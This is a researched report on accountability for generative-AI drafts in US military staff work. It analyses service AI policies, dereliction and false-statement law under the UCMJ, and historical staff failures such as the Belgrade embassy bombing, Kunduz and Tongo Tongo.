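Both the 2024 guidance and the 2026 message appear to be in force. The message bases the duty to verify on the U.S. Marine Corps' *Communicating the Release of USMC Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which circulated the 2024 guidance, and Marine Corps University cites both texts in its own AI policy. Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a plain-language guide for Marines, still treated the message as current after July 2026. The guide sets a higher standard than the message because it calls for independent verification of every fact,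 citation and figure. An officer who checked a figure by asking the model that produced it would not meet the guide's standard, but could argue that they had met the official one.

### GenAI.mil and the department-wide rules

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. It now also offers Grok and ChatGPT Mil so that users can compare answers from different models, according to the U.S. Air Force's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. MeriTalk reported that the Air Force has adopted the platform, and Edwards (2026) reports in *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* that the Navy has too.

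The platform displays a reminder to double-check everything, according to an account from Joint Base San Antonio. The same account quotes Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, who expected every member of the department to start using the tool immediately and wanted AI in their routine "every single day". An Army officer is therefore told to use the tool daily and to double-check everything it produces. An officer can do both, but checking takes back some of the time savings that make the tool attractive.

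The January message cleared GenAI.mil for controlled unclassified information (sensitive material below the level of official secrets) but not for classified information. Plans for a real attack are normally classified, so an officer drafting a wartime fuel estimate would probably need another system. This could be CamoGPT, an Army tool available on both unclassified and secret networks in 2024. The accountability sentence in the U.S. Marine Corps message is about GenAI.mil, so for a draft from another system, a Marine has to rely on the 2024 guidance, which covers generative AI in general.

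The services wrote their rules under interim guidance that the Pentagon issued in October 2023 and never published. DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI* reports a spokesperson's summary of it. According to the summary, all personnel are accountable for "outcomes and decisions" reached with generative AI's help and should cross-check its output, and the department encourages labels. The Marine message of 2026 still cites this guidance. "All personnel" covers both the captain and the section chief, which the Army's "System Users" may not. Accountability for "outcomes" is harder to defend, because a logistics officer who properly states the risk to a convoy should not have to answer for the ambush. But the word comes from a spokesperson's summary, so it is weak evidence of what the guidance itself requires.

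The Department of Defense has written a much fuller rule for its press officers. Its *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a plan, before anyone generates material for release, that identifies who will review it. It suggests checking, among other things, whether newer sources show that the information is out of date. If AI created the central content, the product must carry a notice, and press staff who repost the material must keep the notice. They must also be able to identify which elements came from AI.

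All of this would be useful for a fuel estimate, especially the check for newer sources when the estimate relies on yesterday's stock count. But the instruction covers only public affairs, so a press release about a fuel convoy falls under a stricter rule on AI than the estimate used to decide whether to send the convoy.

The Navy's 2023 memorandum put more of the burden on leaders. Federal News Network reported that it held an organization's leadership responsible and accountable for users' violations and for unintended consequences. It's unclear whether that rule is still in force, because the Marine guidance of December 2024 lists the memorandum as superseded, but the Marine message of January 2026 cites it as a reference. AFCEA's *U.S. Navy* describes the Navy's more recent work as expanding AI training and adoption.

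The Air Force's nearest equivalent is a 2025 doctrine note. The U.S. Air Force's *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting* describes the note as encouraging responsible use of AI in line with department policy, so an airman with a doubtful estimate still has to consult the department's rules.

| Rule | Who answers | For what | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim guidance, 2023, as DefenseScoop reported it | All personnel | Outcomes and decisions | Encouraged |
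| U.S. Army memorandum, 2024 | "System Users" | Input, acceptance, products and decisions | Users "should" add one |
| U.S. Marine Corps guidance, 2024 | System users | Input, accepted output, products and decisions | Users are responsible for it |
| Department of Defense public affairs instruction, 2025 | Reviewers whom a plan identifies | Checking material before release | Required if AI created the central content |
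| U.S. Marine Corps message, 2026 | "The user" | Products derived from GenAI.mil | No separate rule |

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office could close some of the gaps, since it oversees AI policy for the whole department. Its officials were still comparing uses of AI with existing policy to find what the policy missed when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed their work in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). They may not get far soon, because the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten posts as of February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

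Allied governments have committed to similar principles. NATO's 2021 strategy on AI calls for clear human responsibility, and Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted a principle in 2022 that human responsibility for AI-enabled systems must be clearly established. Either principle would count against an estimate that nobody is responsible for. But both apply to whole systems, and neither specifies whether the captain or the section chief is responsible.

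### How the Army's doctrine writers check their own work

The Army's doctrine writers also use language models, and they describe a stricter duty than the memorandum does. For *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, Stenson (2026) interviewed members of the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth. Its director, Richard Creed, said that humans would review every line a model produces, and that this works only if the reviewers "know their business".

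One of their own mistakes shows why the second condition matters. A model wrote a doctrine test question from an outdated manual, and the error came to light only because the person building the test was an expert on the topic. This is the same kind of mistake as the road-march figure. The question presumably read well, and a reviewer could have checked every line without noticing that the source was obsolete.

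Lt. Col. Scott McMahan, one of the writers, compares the model to a resourceful young officer who doesn't know everything but can save some time. In one case the tool drafted three paragraphs and the writers kept a single sentence. The comparison is a good guide to how much to trust a draft, but not to who is accountable for it. A section chief can ask a young officer where the 30,000 gallons came from and hold that officer to account for a careless answer. The chief can ask a model the same question but can't hold it to account, so the people who handled the draft remain accountable.

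The directorate also has advantages that a brigade lacks. It is training every writer in the basics and plans to have one AI expert in each division. It also has more time, since a manual traditionally takes years to write, while the brigade at Fort Polk had about 23 hours for an order. A logistics officer with a full estimate due that night is much less able to review every line than a writer who keeps one sentence out of three paragraphs.

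### One draft, several officers

Suppose a captain uses a model to estimate the fuel supply and gets 72 hours. A major tidies the wording, and the head of the logistics section forwards it to the commander.

The Army memorandum most clearly covers the captain, who chose the input and accepted the output by passing it on. In a Marine unit, both Marine texts would cover the captain too. Whether the rules cover the major depends on what counts as a user. A major who reworked the draft inside the tool is plainly a user, but one who edited it as an ordinary document may not even know that a model wrote it.

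The section chief forwards the estimate but may never have opened the tool that drafted it. The Army memorandum makes "System Users" responsible for the product, and it's unclear whether that term includes the chief. Other rules do cover the chief. The Pentagon's interim guidance applies to all personnel, and ADP 6-0, the Army's command manual, holds subordinates accountable for how they use delegated authority, regardless of who or what wrote the draft. A brigade could also remove the doubt by listing everyone who handles machine drafts as a user, since the memorandum makes commands responsible for identifying their users.

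All three officers may be responsible for the estimate, but no rule divides the work among them. No rule specifies whether the major must look up the consumption rate or may assume that the captain did, so each officer could reasonably believe that another had checked it.

The label can also be lost before the estimate reaches the chief. The Army's rule covers documents that a tool created even in part, so the finished estimate should carry a label. But the memorandum doesn't make the major responsible for keeping the captain's label when pasting the text into a new file. If the label is lost, the chief still has the ordinary duty to check a subordinate's work, but no reason to suspect the errors typical of a model.

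### An update that nobody requested

Now suppose an AI agent keeps the estimate current. At three in the morning it reads the fuel points, lowers the recorded stock from 90,000 to 80,000 gallons, and changes the estimate of how long the fuel will last from 72 hours to 64. The commander reads the new figure at five, before anyone in the logistics section has seen it. The agent is still using the consumption rate for a road march, and in an attack the fuel would last about 43 hours.

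The Army memorandum assumes that a person accepts or rejects each output, and developers are supposed to build tools that let users do so. If the display has no such step, nobody has accepted the 64-hour figure, and the logistics officer is not inherently responsible for raw output. The system's owner may have violated the guidance by leaving the step out. An officer who set up the agent and gave it the wrong table is probably responsible too, because the table counts as input. The case is much weaker against an officer who inherited the agent from a predecessor.

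The Marine message fits this case even less well. It describes agents as a future feature, with no date. It makes "the user" accountable, and the only person using the system at five in the morning is the commander.

The ordinary rule applies again once an officer copies the 64 hours into a briefing, because that officer has accepted the figure. The gap is therefore limited to estimates that reach the commander without passing through a staff officer, and it is likely to matter more as agents spread. In August 2026, Salesforce announced that the Defense Department and the Army's Human Resources Command had approved its autonomous agents for work with sensitive information (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks*). That work is administrative, but the Pentagon's Agent Network is meant to bring options to commanders in the same unprompted way.

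### A summary built on a summary

In the last case, a battalion reports holding 30,000 gallons of fuel, 6,000 of them contaminated. The battalion's AI tool condenses the report and leaves out the contamination. A second tool at brigade adds up the battalions' summaries and drafts an estimate that lists 90,000 gallons on hand, although only 84,000 are usable.

The Army memorandum covers both the battalion officer and the brigade officer. If the battalion officer read the summary and sent it up, that officer is responsible for it as a product. The brigade officer who fed it into the second tool is solely responsible for that input, and then for the estimate.

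The memorandum doesn't specify how far back an officer must check to verify an estimate. The brigade officer can compare the estimate with the battalion summaries, add up the stocks, get 90,000 gallons, and reasonably claim to have checked it, but only the original report shows the missing 6,000 gallons. If the battalion's summary were labeled, the brigade officer would at least know that a model had condensed it. The public affairs instruction comes closest to covering this situation, because it requires staff to pass notices on and to know which parts came from AI, but it doesn't apply to estimates.

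The position is worse if the software passes the summary along automatically, because nobody at battalion has accepted it. The brigade officer then answers for an input they did not choose and may not be able to see. The two tools may also belong to different systems. Garciga told Breaking Defense that Palantir, SAP and Salesforce were each building generative AI into their Army software in their own way. System owners have to keep the inputs and outputs as records, so an investigator might eventually trace the missing fuel, but only after the brigade had planned its attack around it.

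## Can an officer be punished for forwarding a false machine draft?

Yes, but the offence depends mostly on what the officer knew. An officer who knowingly sends a false figure to deceive the commander has lied in an official document, which is a crime under US military law. An officer who never looked at the figure may have committed a lesser offence, dereliction of duty. An officer who took reasonable care and still missed the error has probably committed no offence, but can still lose their job over the mistake.

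The Uniform Code of Military Justice is the federal statute that makes these acts crimes for members of the US armed forces. The accompanying Manual for Courts-Martial lists the elements of each offence, which a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt, and sets the maximum punishment. The latest edition listed in the Joint Service Committee on Military Justice's *Current Publications* dates from 2024, and the President amended it that December. No article of the Code mentions AI, so a prosecutor has to charge an officer who forwards a false machine draft under older offences about carelessness and lying.

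### Dereliction of duty

Article 92 of the Code covers disobedience and dereliction of duty. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a handbook for lawyers, reprints the Manual's text on it. To convict an officer of dereliction, a prosecutor must prove that:

- the officer had a certain duty;
- the officer knew of the duty or reasonably should have known of it;
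- the officer failed in it wilfully, through neglect, or through culpable inefficiency.

Wilful means intentional. Neglect means using less care than a reasonably prudent person would have used in the same or similar circumstances. Culpable inefficiency means doing the job badly without a reasonable or just excuse.

The duty should be fairly easy to prove. It can come from a regulation, an order, a unit's standard operating procedure or a custom of the service, and completed staff work is arguably such a custom. Training manuals, or testimony from people who have held the same job, can also show what the officer should have known. For example, an experienced logistics officer could testify that anyone in the post checks the consumption rate.

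The leading case on how careless an officer must be to be punished began with a night exercise in the desert in August 1988. Lieutenant Lawson, a Marine, had to post road guides in pairs at four checkpoints and hand in a list of their names. Lawson left Lance Corporal Rother alone, about 400 yards from the right checkpoint, ignored warnings from two other Marines, and made no list. Nobody picked Rother up afterwards, and Rother died of exposure.

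A court-martial convicted Lawson of negligent dereliction, among other offences. On appeal, Lawson argued that officers need more latitude in tactical decisions, much as appeal courts give defense lawyers latitude over trial tactics, and that only gross negligence should be enough to convict. Sullivan (1993) rejected this argument for the highest US military court in *United States v. Lawson*, holding that simple negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care, is enough when anyone fails to perform a duty of any kind.

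Sullivan also pointed out that dereliction doesn't depend on what happens to the mission. An officer who forwards a fuel estimate without reading it could therefore be guilty even if the next convoy arrives early and nobody runs out of fuel.

But Lawson's duties were unusually concrete. Anyone can see whether two Marines are standing at a checkpoint, while verifying an estimate is a matter of degree. The court accepted that whoever decides the facts must consider the nature and complexity of the duty. It was also less certain about duties performed badly than about duties not performed at all, because older naval law seems to have required gross negligence for poor performance. An officer who checks an estimate poorly may therefore have a better defense than one who doesn't check it at all.

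In *United States v. Blanks* (Ohlson, 2018), the same court declined to overrule the simple-negligence standard, partly because the offence carries a limited punishment. The maximum for negligent dereliction is three months' confinement and the loss of two-thirds of pay for three months. If the dereliction results in death or grievous bodily harm, the maximum confinement rises to 18 months.

The Manual exempts ineptitude, such as that of a recruit who tries hard in rifle training but still fails to qualify. In *United States v. Kelchner*, a 1966 case about a failure to supervise adequately, the court similarly explained that inadequate work isn't negligent in itself. This could help the artillery officer who stands in as logistics planner and doesn't recognize a road-march rate. But a prudent officer who is new to a field would ask someone who knows it, so failing to ask might still be negligent.

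### Are the AI rules binding orders?

A prosecutor might prefer to charge the officer with violating the Army's AI memorandum. Violating a general order or regulation carries up to two years' confinement, and the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the officer knew of the order.

This charge would probably fail. Only the President, the secretaries of defense and of the military departments, and senior commanders can issue general orders, and the memorandum was signed by the Army's chief information officer. The Manual also warns that rules which only give guidelines or advice may not be enforceable in this way. That weakens the charge further, because the memorandum says that users "should" verify their output.

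The prosecutor could try the part of Article 92 on disobeying other lawful orders, which also covers written regulations that aren't general ones. That would require proof that the officer actually knew of the memorandum, and the word "should" would cause the same difficulty. Charging dereliction, with the memorandum as evidence of a duty to check, makes more sense.

A general commanding a division could make the rule firmer with a general order requiring a named officer to trace every consumption rate to its source. But the two-year maximum for breaking it might not apply, because the Manual sets a lower one if the same conduct would have been a specific, lesser offence without the order. Forwarding an unchecked estimate will often be negligent dereliction anyway, which would bring the maximum back to three months. The main benefit of the order would be to make clear who has to check what.

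### False official statement

Article 107 is about lying. As the United States Code's *False official statements; false swearing* (2021) sets out, it punishes anyone who signs a false official document, or makes another false official statement, "with intent to deceive" and "knowing it to be false". MC Military Law's *Article 107 False Official Statements*, a law firm's guide, divides this into four elements:

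- the accused signed an official document or made an official statement;
- it was false in certain particulars;
- the accused knew this when signing or making it;
- the accused intended to deceive.

*Generative AI at the DoW*, an article from another law firm, Tully Legal, describes a much stricter rule. It argues that whoever signs a document from an AI tool is liable for any false information in it, and it lists hallucinated content under Article 107.

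That can't be right for an officer who believed the draft. Suppose the model invents a refuelling point and the officer signs the estimate without noticing. The document is official and false, which meets two of the four elements, but the officer didn't know it was false and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. *UCMJ Article 107*, from a third firm, Jordan UCMJ Law, says that negligence, carelessness and even recklessness are not enough to prove intent to deceive. All three firms sell legal services, so none is a neutral authority, but the wording of the statute plainly supports Jordan UCMJ Law on this point.

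Tully Legal also says that "the robot did it" is no defense. This is sound advice for an officer charged with dereliction, who had a duty to check the machine's work. It is too sweeping for a charge under Article 107, because an officer who honestly believed the machine's figure didn't know it was false.

An officer who uses the machine to lie can be punished for it. Article 77 of the Code makes a person guilty of an offence that they bring about by knowingly setting in motion an "inanimate agency", in the words of the 2018 Manual text from the Joint Service Committee on Military Justice. A captain who gives the model a false consumption rate so that it will produce a reassuring answer is as guilty as if they had typed the answer themselves.

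The same text gives the example of someone who hides drugs in a car and persuades an unsuspecting driver to take it onto a military base. The person who hid the drugs is guilty of bringing them in, and the driver has committed no crime. A section chief who signs the captain's doctored estimate in good faith is in much the same position as the driver, at least under Article 107. Whether the chief should have checked the rate is a separate question, under Article 92.

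Article 107 may matter more for what officers claim about their own review. Suppose the estimate states that the logistics section has verified all figures, but the officer who signed it verified none. That statement is false and the officer knows it, even if every figure is correct. The prosecutor would still have to prove intent to deceive, which would be harder if everyone in the headquarters treated the statement as a formality.

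### Four versions of the fuel case

In each version, the logistics officer forwards the model's estimate that the fuel will last 72 hours, a figure based on road-march consumption. The brigade attacks and runs out of fuel in 48 hours.

If the officer knew that the right answer was 48 hours and sent 72 hours to mislead the commander, Article 107 applies. So does wilful dereliction, which carries up to six months' confinement. It is hard to prove what the officer knew, but the prompts that the Army requires system owners to keep could help. An officer who had asked the model to redo the calculation with the attack rate, and then sent the old answer, would struggle to claim ignorance. An officer who sent 72 hours with a note that the rate looked too low would not be deceiving anyone.

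An officer who forwards a machine-drafted estimate unread has probably committed negligent dereliction, because a reasonably prudent logistics officer reads an estimate before sending it. The dereliction could be wilful if the officer knew of a duty to check and deliberately ignored it. If soldiers died, a prosecutor could seek the higher maximum punishment, but would have to prove that the officer's failure caused the deaths. That may be difficult when the commander's decision and the enemy's attack came between the failure and the deaths.

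**The officer checked what time allowed.** Suppose the officer had fifteen minutes, confirmed the stock with the fuel point, redid the division, and told the commander that nobody had confirmed the consumption rate. This is probably not an offence, because a court has to consider the deadline when judging the officer's care. An officer who spent that time correcting the formatting would be in a weaker position. So would one who never mentioned the unconfirmed rate, since a warning takes only a few seconds.

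An officer whose superior ordered the draft sent unchecked has a defense unless the officer knew that the order was unlawful, or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. A chief of staff who needs a rough figure in five minutes can normally give such an order. If a higher headquarters has made the check mandatory, the chief may lack the authority to waive it, but the officer would still have a defense unless the conflict between the order and the requirement was known or obvious.

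Refusing to send the draft would be much riskier than sending it. Wilfully disobeying a superior commissioned officer carries up to five years' confinement, or death in time of war, compared with up to three months for negligent dereliction. An officer would sensibly obey and tell the commander that nobody has checked the figure. The defense of obedience to orders would not cover an officer who obeyed an order to tell the commander that the figure had passed a check, because that is an order to lie.

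| What the officer did | False official statement? | Dereliction of duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the figure was false and meant to deceive | Yes | Yes, wilful; up to 6 months |
| Did not look | No, unless the officer claimed to have checked | Probably, by neglect; up to 3 months, or 18 if it caused death or grievous harm |
| Checked what time allowed and reported the gap | No | Probably not |
| Obeyed an order to send it unchecked, and reported this | No | Probably not |

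Another article could in theory make neglect near the enemy a more serious offence. My Military Lawyers' *UCMJ Article 99* explains that misbehavior before the enemy includes neglect that endangers the safety of a command. A brigade about to attack may well count as being before the enemy. But this part of the article concerns people with a duty to defend the endangered unit or place, so it would be hard to apply to a fuel estimate.

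British and Australian military law also punish negligent work. In Britain, a court-martial convicted two soldiers of negligently performing a duty after one of them fired a machine-gun round that caused a death. The appeal court reduced their sentences to 15 and 12 months' detention, according to Counsel's *R v Price and another*. In Australia, the Office of the Judge Advocate General's *Case Summary* (2024) records that a corporal pleaded guilty to negligence in performance of duty, as the alternative to a dangerous conduct charge. Neither case involved staff work, so they don't help much in predicting how a court would judge a careless estimate.

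### Consequences without a trial

Commanders have several faster ways than a court-martial to deal with a bad fuel figure. Ohlson describes nonjudicial punishment under Article 15 of the Code as one way to hold service members accountable for dereliction. The commander hears the case and can impose limited penalties without a trial. In the Army, the commander must be convinced of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the accused can usually demand a court-martial instead.

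Administrative measures need less proof, and they don't require anyone to name an offence. An Army commander can appoint an officer to investigate what went wrong, and the investigator's findings need only be more likely true than not. The investigation isn't a punishment, but it often supplies the grounds for what comes next:

- **Reprimand.** A superior criticizes the officer in writing. If a general signs the letter, it can go into the officer's permanent file after the officer has had a chance to reply.
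- **Relief.** A commander who has lost confidence in the officer removes them from the post.
- **Evaluation report.** The officer's superiors record poor judgment in the periodic report that promotion boards read.

Tully Legal adds that misusing AI can lead to separation from the service or loss of a security clearance, though its example is an officer who put classified material into GenAI.mil, not one who forwarded a wrong figure. The British Army also has formal procedures outside its courts, which its *Administrative Action* (2015) divides into minor and major action.

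These measures can be used against an officer whom the criminal law would not punish. If the brigade stalls in front of the enemy, the commander may still decide that it needs a different logistics officer, even if the current one had fifteen minutes to check the draft and used them well. This may be reasonable, since a commander must be able to rely on the staff and no officer has a right to a particular post. But a lower standard of proof makes it easier to mistake a bad outcome for bad work. An officer's best protection against this is a written record of what they checked and what they had no time to check.

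### Staff work and war crimes

International criminal law also holds staff officers liable if they take part in crimes. After the Second World War, American tribunals at Nuremberg tried German generals and several of their staff officers, and had to decide whether an officer who commanded nobody could be guilty of crimes his headquarters had ordered.

The Hostages case, which ended in February 1948, concerned killings in occupied southeastern Europe. According to Harvard Law School's *Transcript for NMT 7* (1948), a defense lawyer compared the staff officer to a court clerk, whom nobody would hold responsible for the judge's sentence. The tribunal acquitted Hermann Foertsch and Kurt von Geitner, both chiefs of staff without command authority.

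Defense lawyers in the High Command case, which ended that October, tried to turn these acquittals into a general rule that a chief of staff could not be responsible for crimes within the command if the commanding general was. The judges refused, accepting the earlier finding as sound law but treating it as a decision on the facts of that case. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949) reprints their judgment at length.

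The judges then said that a staff officer commits a crime by putting a basic idea that is criminal under international law into the form of a military order, personally or through subordinates, or by taking personal action to see that the order reaches the units that will carry it out. Several defendants claimed to have softened their superiors' orders in the interests of legality and humanity. The judges reasoned that men with that much discretion "were not mere transcribers of orders" and could have used it for other ends too.

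The judgment also protects staff officers who took no part in a crime. A chief of staff has no authority over subordinate units, so his position alone does not make him guilty of crimes within the command. He can only report them to the commanding general.

A careless fuel estimate is far outside this law, which requires a crime that the officer took part in. In the Hostages judgment, excerpted by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the tribunal held that acts in war create no criminal liability if the laws of war don't prohibit them. Those laws don't prohibit a staff officer from misjudging how long the brigade's own fuel will last. The High Command judges also required a voluntary personal act, done with knowledge that it was criminal. An officer who forwards the 72-hour estimate in good faith has no such knowledge.

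Drafting an order by machine can come closer to a punishable offence. If a commander wants prisoners shot and a staff officer has a model turn that wish into a properly formatted order, the officer is as guilty as if they had typed it themselves. The judges had already covered officers who worked through subordinates, and there is no good reason to treat officers who work through software more leniently.

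The right outcome is harder to determine when the criminal instruction comes from an error. Suppose a tool turns a recorded planning session into a draft order and drops the word "not" from "do not fire on the village". A staff officer sends it out unread, and a battalion obeys. For field commanders who passed on their superiors' orders, the High Command judges required that the order be criminal on its face or that the commander knew it was criminal. This order might be criminal on its face, but the officer never read it. Because the judges insisted on knowledge, the officer is probably not a war criminal, and dereliction of duty would be the likelier charge. But the orders in that case were all intentional, so the judges had no reason to consider one issued by mistake.

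## Who was punished when earlier staff work failed?

Nobody went to trial over three of the best-known failures of American military staff work: the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, and the ambush at Tongo Tongo, Niger, in 2017. Superiors instead used reprimands, removal from command and, in one case, dismissal. The Pentagon has not published its findings on a fourth case, the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, so the public doesn't know who was at fault.

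The three older cases predate the use of language models for staff work, but they are useful because a machine draft could easily contain similar errors, such as a wrong location or a copied form.

### A wrong location in Belgrade

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and wounding 20. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 meters away.

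The mistake that led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy began in a target nomination, a package that proposes a building for attack and gives its coordinates. Tenet (1999), in *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, explained to Congress how the CIA had prepared it. The CIA knew the street address of the supply agency it meant to target, but none of its three maps marked the building. An intelligence officer estimated the position with a land-navigation technique that the military teaches for finding distant objects. The technique gives only an approximate location, and here the officer's estimate was the embassy's location.

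According to a summary by FAIR, a media watchdog, a New York Times investigation in April 2000 found that the analyst who drafted the proposal had no targeting experience and worked in a small CIA office that tracked the spread of missiles and of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. On their own initiative, the analyst downloaded a targeting form from a secure Pentagon computer, filled it in and sent it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The completed form made the proposal look more advanced than it was, as polished machine drafts can.

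CIA staff discussed the nomination at three meetings, and nobody explained or questioned how the analyst had found the location. The package went forward without a caveat, so reviewers at US European Command and on the Joint Staff assumed the location was right. They compared the coordinates with a database entry that a mapping analyst had made for the same target, a check that Tenet called circular. They also checked for nearby embassies, hospitals and other protected sites, but every database still had the Chinese embassy at its old address, about four miles away. Nobody consulted the American officials who had visited the new building.

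Senior American and NATO planners then approved the proposal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA ‘Nominated’ Target NATO Mistakenly Hit*. Deputy Secretary of Defense Hamre gave the Pentagon's account in *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (1999). He testified that senior officers don't normally question how planners located a target, but that they would have here if the folder had described the method.

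Hamre added that American forces struck over 900 targets in the campaign and misidentified only this one during target development, a success rate of about 99.9 percent. That record probably helps explain why nobody questioned its location, since a reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct locations has little reason to suspect the next one.

One intelligence officer who had no part in the nomination did have doubts. The officer remembered that the supply agency was a block away from the marked building and telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike. The officer then found supporting evidence but left for training before passing it on. On May 7 the officer called Naples again and learned that the aircraft was already on its way. Tenet said that recollections of the conversation differ. Officers in Naples told the New York Times that the intelligence officer hadn't made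 the problem sound serious enough.

### Who paid for the Belgrade error

In April 2000 the CIA fired the employee it blamed for the wrong target location in the Chinese Embassy bombing and punished six others, including one senior official and four managers. The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing* reported penalties ranging from oral warnings to letters of reprimand. Swan's *CIA-EMBASSY* (2000) reported that they also barred the recipients from raises and promotions for a year. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) put the number punished at eight, including the person fired, rather than seven. China also rejected the entire US explanation, arguing that the embassy and the intended target looked nothing alike.

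The CIA's stated reason for the punishments was that officers at all levels had failed to verify the target's identity and location. According to the CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), the board that reviewed their conduct had asked more specific questions: who normally reviewed this kind of work, whether anyone had passed on doubts about the location, and why someone who heard on the day of the bombing that the building might be the wrong one hadn't told a supervisor.

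These questions suggest that an officer who had marked the location as uncertain would have been in a much better position. Tenet also specifically praised an official who had raised concerns early, although the warning did not stop the strike.

Some of those punished thought they were taking the blame for a broken system. A lawyer for one of them called the group scapegoats. Another CIA officer sued, claiming that the bombing could have been avoided if the officer's boss had consulted people who knew Belgrade firsthand. The officer's lawyers said mid- and lower-ranking staff were "falsely blamed" (Associated Press, *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*, 2001).

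The criticism of the databases was fair. Hess (2000), in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures*, reported that Tenet had identified their poor condition as a top concern two months before the bombing. Tenet also told Congress that managers routinely gave database work a low priority. The analyst was responsible for using an unsuitable technique and not warning anyone about it, but not for the neglect of the databases.

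At the Pentagon, by contrast, Hamre found no intentional wrongdoing and concluded that the Defense Department should fix its procedures, though he accepted that the bombing was ultimately the department's error. The announced penalties all went to CIA employees, although military reviewers had missed the same mistake. None of the CIA employees was charged with dereliction, which is a crime under the military code, and as civilians they were not subject to that code.

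### The Kunduz hospital

On October 3, 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people by MSF's count. The crew was looking for a different building, which the Taliban had seized. General John Campbell, then the American commander in Afghanistan, said the coordinates had led the crew to an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description.

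In Kunduz, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters about a minute before firing. The staff there had access to a no-strike list that included the hospital, but didn't notice the match. Comparing the two sets of coordinates would have identified the hospital, though the staff had very little time to do it. In Belgrade, the standard checks could not have found the embassy because the databases were wrong.

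US Central Command announced in April 2016 that 16 service members, including a general, had received administrative or disciplinary measures for the 2015 airstrike on the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The measures included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counseling and retraining. Central Command didn't publish the names, so it's hard to tell how much of the blame fell on the staff. Investigators found violations of the law of armed conflict but no war crime, because the crew hadn't known the building was a hospital. MSF said the penalties were out of proportion to the deaths.

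### A copied mission concept in Niger

On October 4, 2017, militants ambushed an American and Nigerien patrol near the village of Tongo Tongo, killing four American and four Nigerien soldiers. The faulty document was the concept of operations, which describes a planned mission so that the right headquarters can approve it.

The patrol set out to capture or kill an Islamic State leader, but its paperwork described a "civil military reconnaissance". Marine Corps Times (2018) reported that an accurate description would have required a higher level of review. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) held the team's commander and the company-level commander above the team responsible for the inaccuracy. The rank chart in AFRICOM's *Executive Summary (EXSUM) of Army Regulation (AR) 15-6 Investigation Findings* lists these posts as a captain's and a major's. Both were commanders, but they were doing staff work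 when they prepared the paperwork.

The official account, AFRICOM's *Niger Report Highlights Bravery of U.S. Troops, Notes Training, Planning Deficiencies*, confirms that the concept did not receive approval at the proper level. The detail about copying comes from the lead investigator, Major General Roger Cloutier, who told reporters that the packet was "identical" to an earlier one. He blamed haste and inattention to detail, and saw no intent to deceive. That explanation is generous, given that the document got the mission's purpose wrong, but a false official statement under Article 107 requires intent to deceive.

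A copied concept, like the road-march figure in the fuel case, may have been accurate for an earlier mission, so a reviewer can spot the mistake only if they know what the patrol is about to do.

But the false description probably didn't cause the deaths. After the first mission, a lieutenant colonel in Chad ordered the team to support a second raid on the same militant, according to Good Morning America. Bad weather turned back the helicopters carrying the other team, and the patrol continued without them. It found an empty campsite and was ambushed on the way back to base. Cloutier and other officials therefore insisted that the paperwork had little to do with the attack, Voice of America reported.

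AFRICOM's investigators also criticized the preparations. The team had not rehearsed, and the acting company-level commander had not arranged emergency medical evacuation with French and Nigerien forces, according to a memorandum from General Thomas Waldhauser, AFRICOM's commander. Waldhauser told reporters that "the responsibility is mine", as National Review reported. He also said that the episode showed confusion about how to get a concept approved, according to The War Zone. That puts part of the blame on the headquarters that wrote the approval rules.

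Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the investigation did not specifically recommend punishing anyone. Later in 2018, the New York Times reported that the military had reprimanded several people, from the team's captain up to the major general in charge of special operations forces in Africa. The Army then withdrew the captain's reprimand.

Task & Purpose's *Military Leaders Sent Them On A Hasty, Ill-Planned Mission* accused the investigators of blaming the dead soldiers more than their leaders. CSIS's *DoD's Report on the Investigation into the 2017 Ambush in Niger* noted that AFRICOM was unlikely to comment on wider policy because it was investigating its own chain of command. The same fact is a reason for some caution about how AFRICOM divided the blame between the patrol and the headquarters above it.

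### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an American missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Newsweek put the death toll at about 120 children. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, an Associated Press article by Frankel (2026), described it as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence for the strike on the Minab school. The most serious allegation, which Press TV credits to CNN in *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), is that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that information on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV is Iranian state media and has an obvious interest in the story, so its version needs confirmation. Press TV's later article, *Pentagon probe finds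 ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), cites officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation as saying that the US knew within hours that it was responsible.

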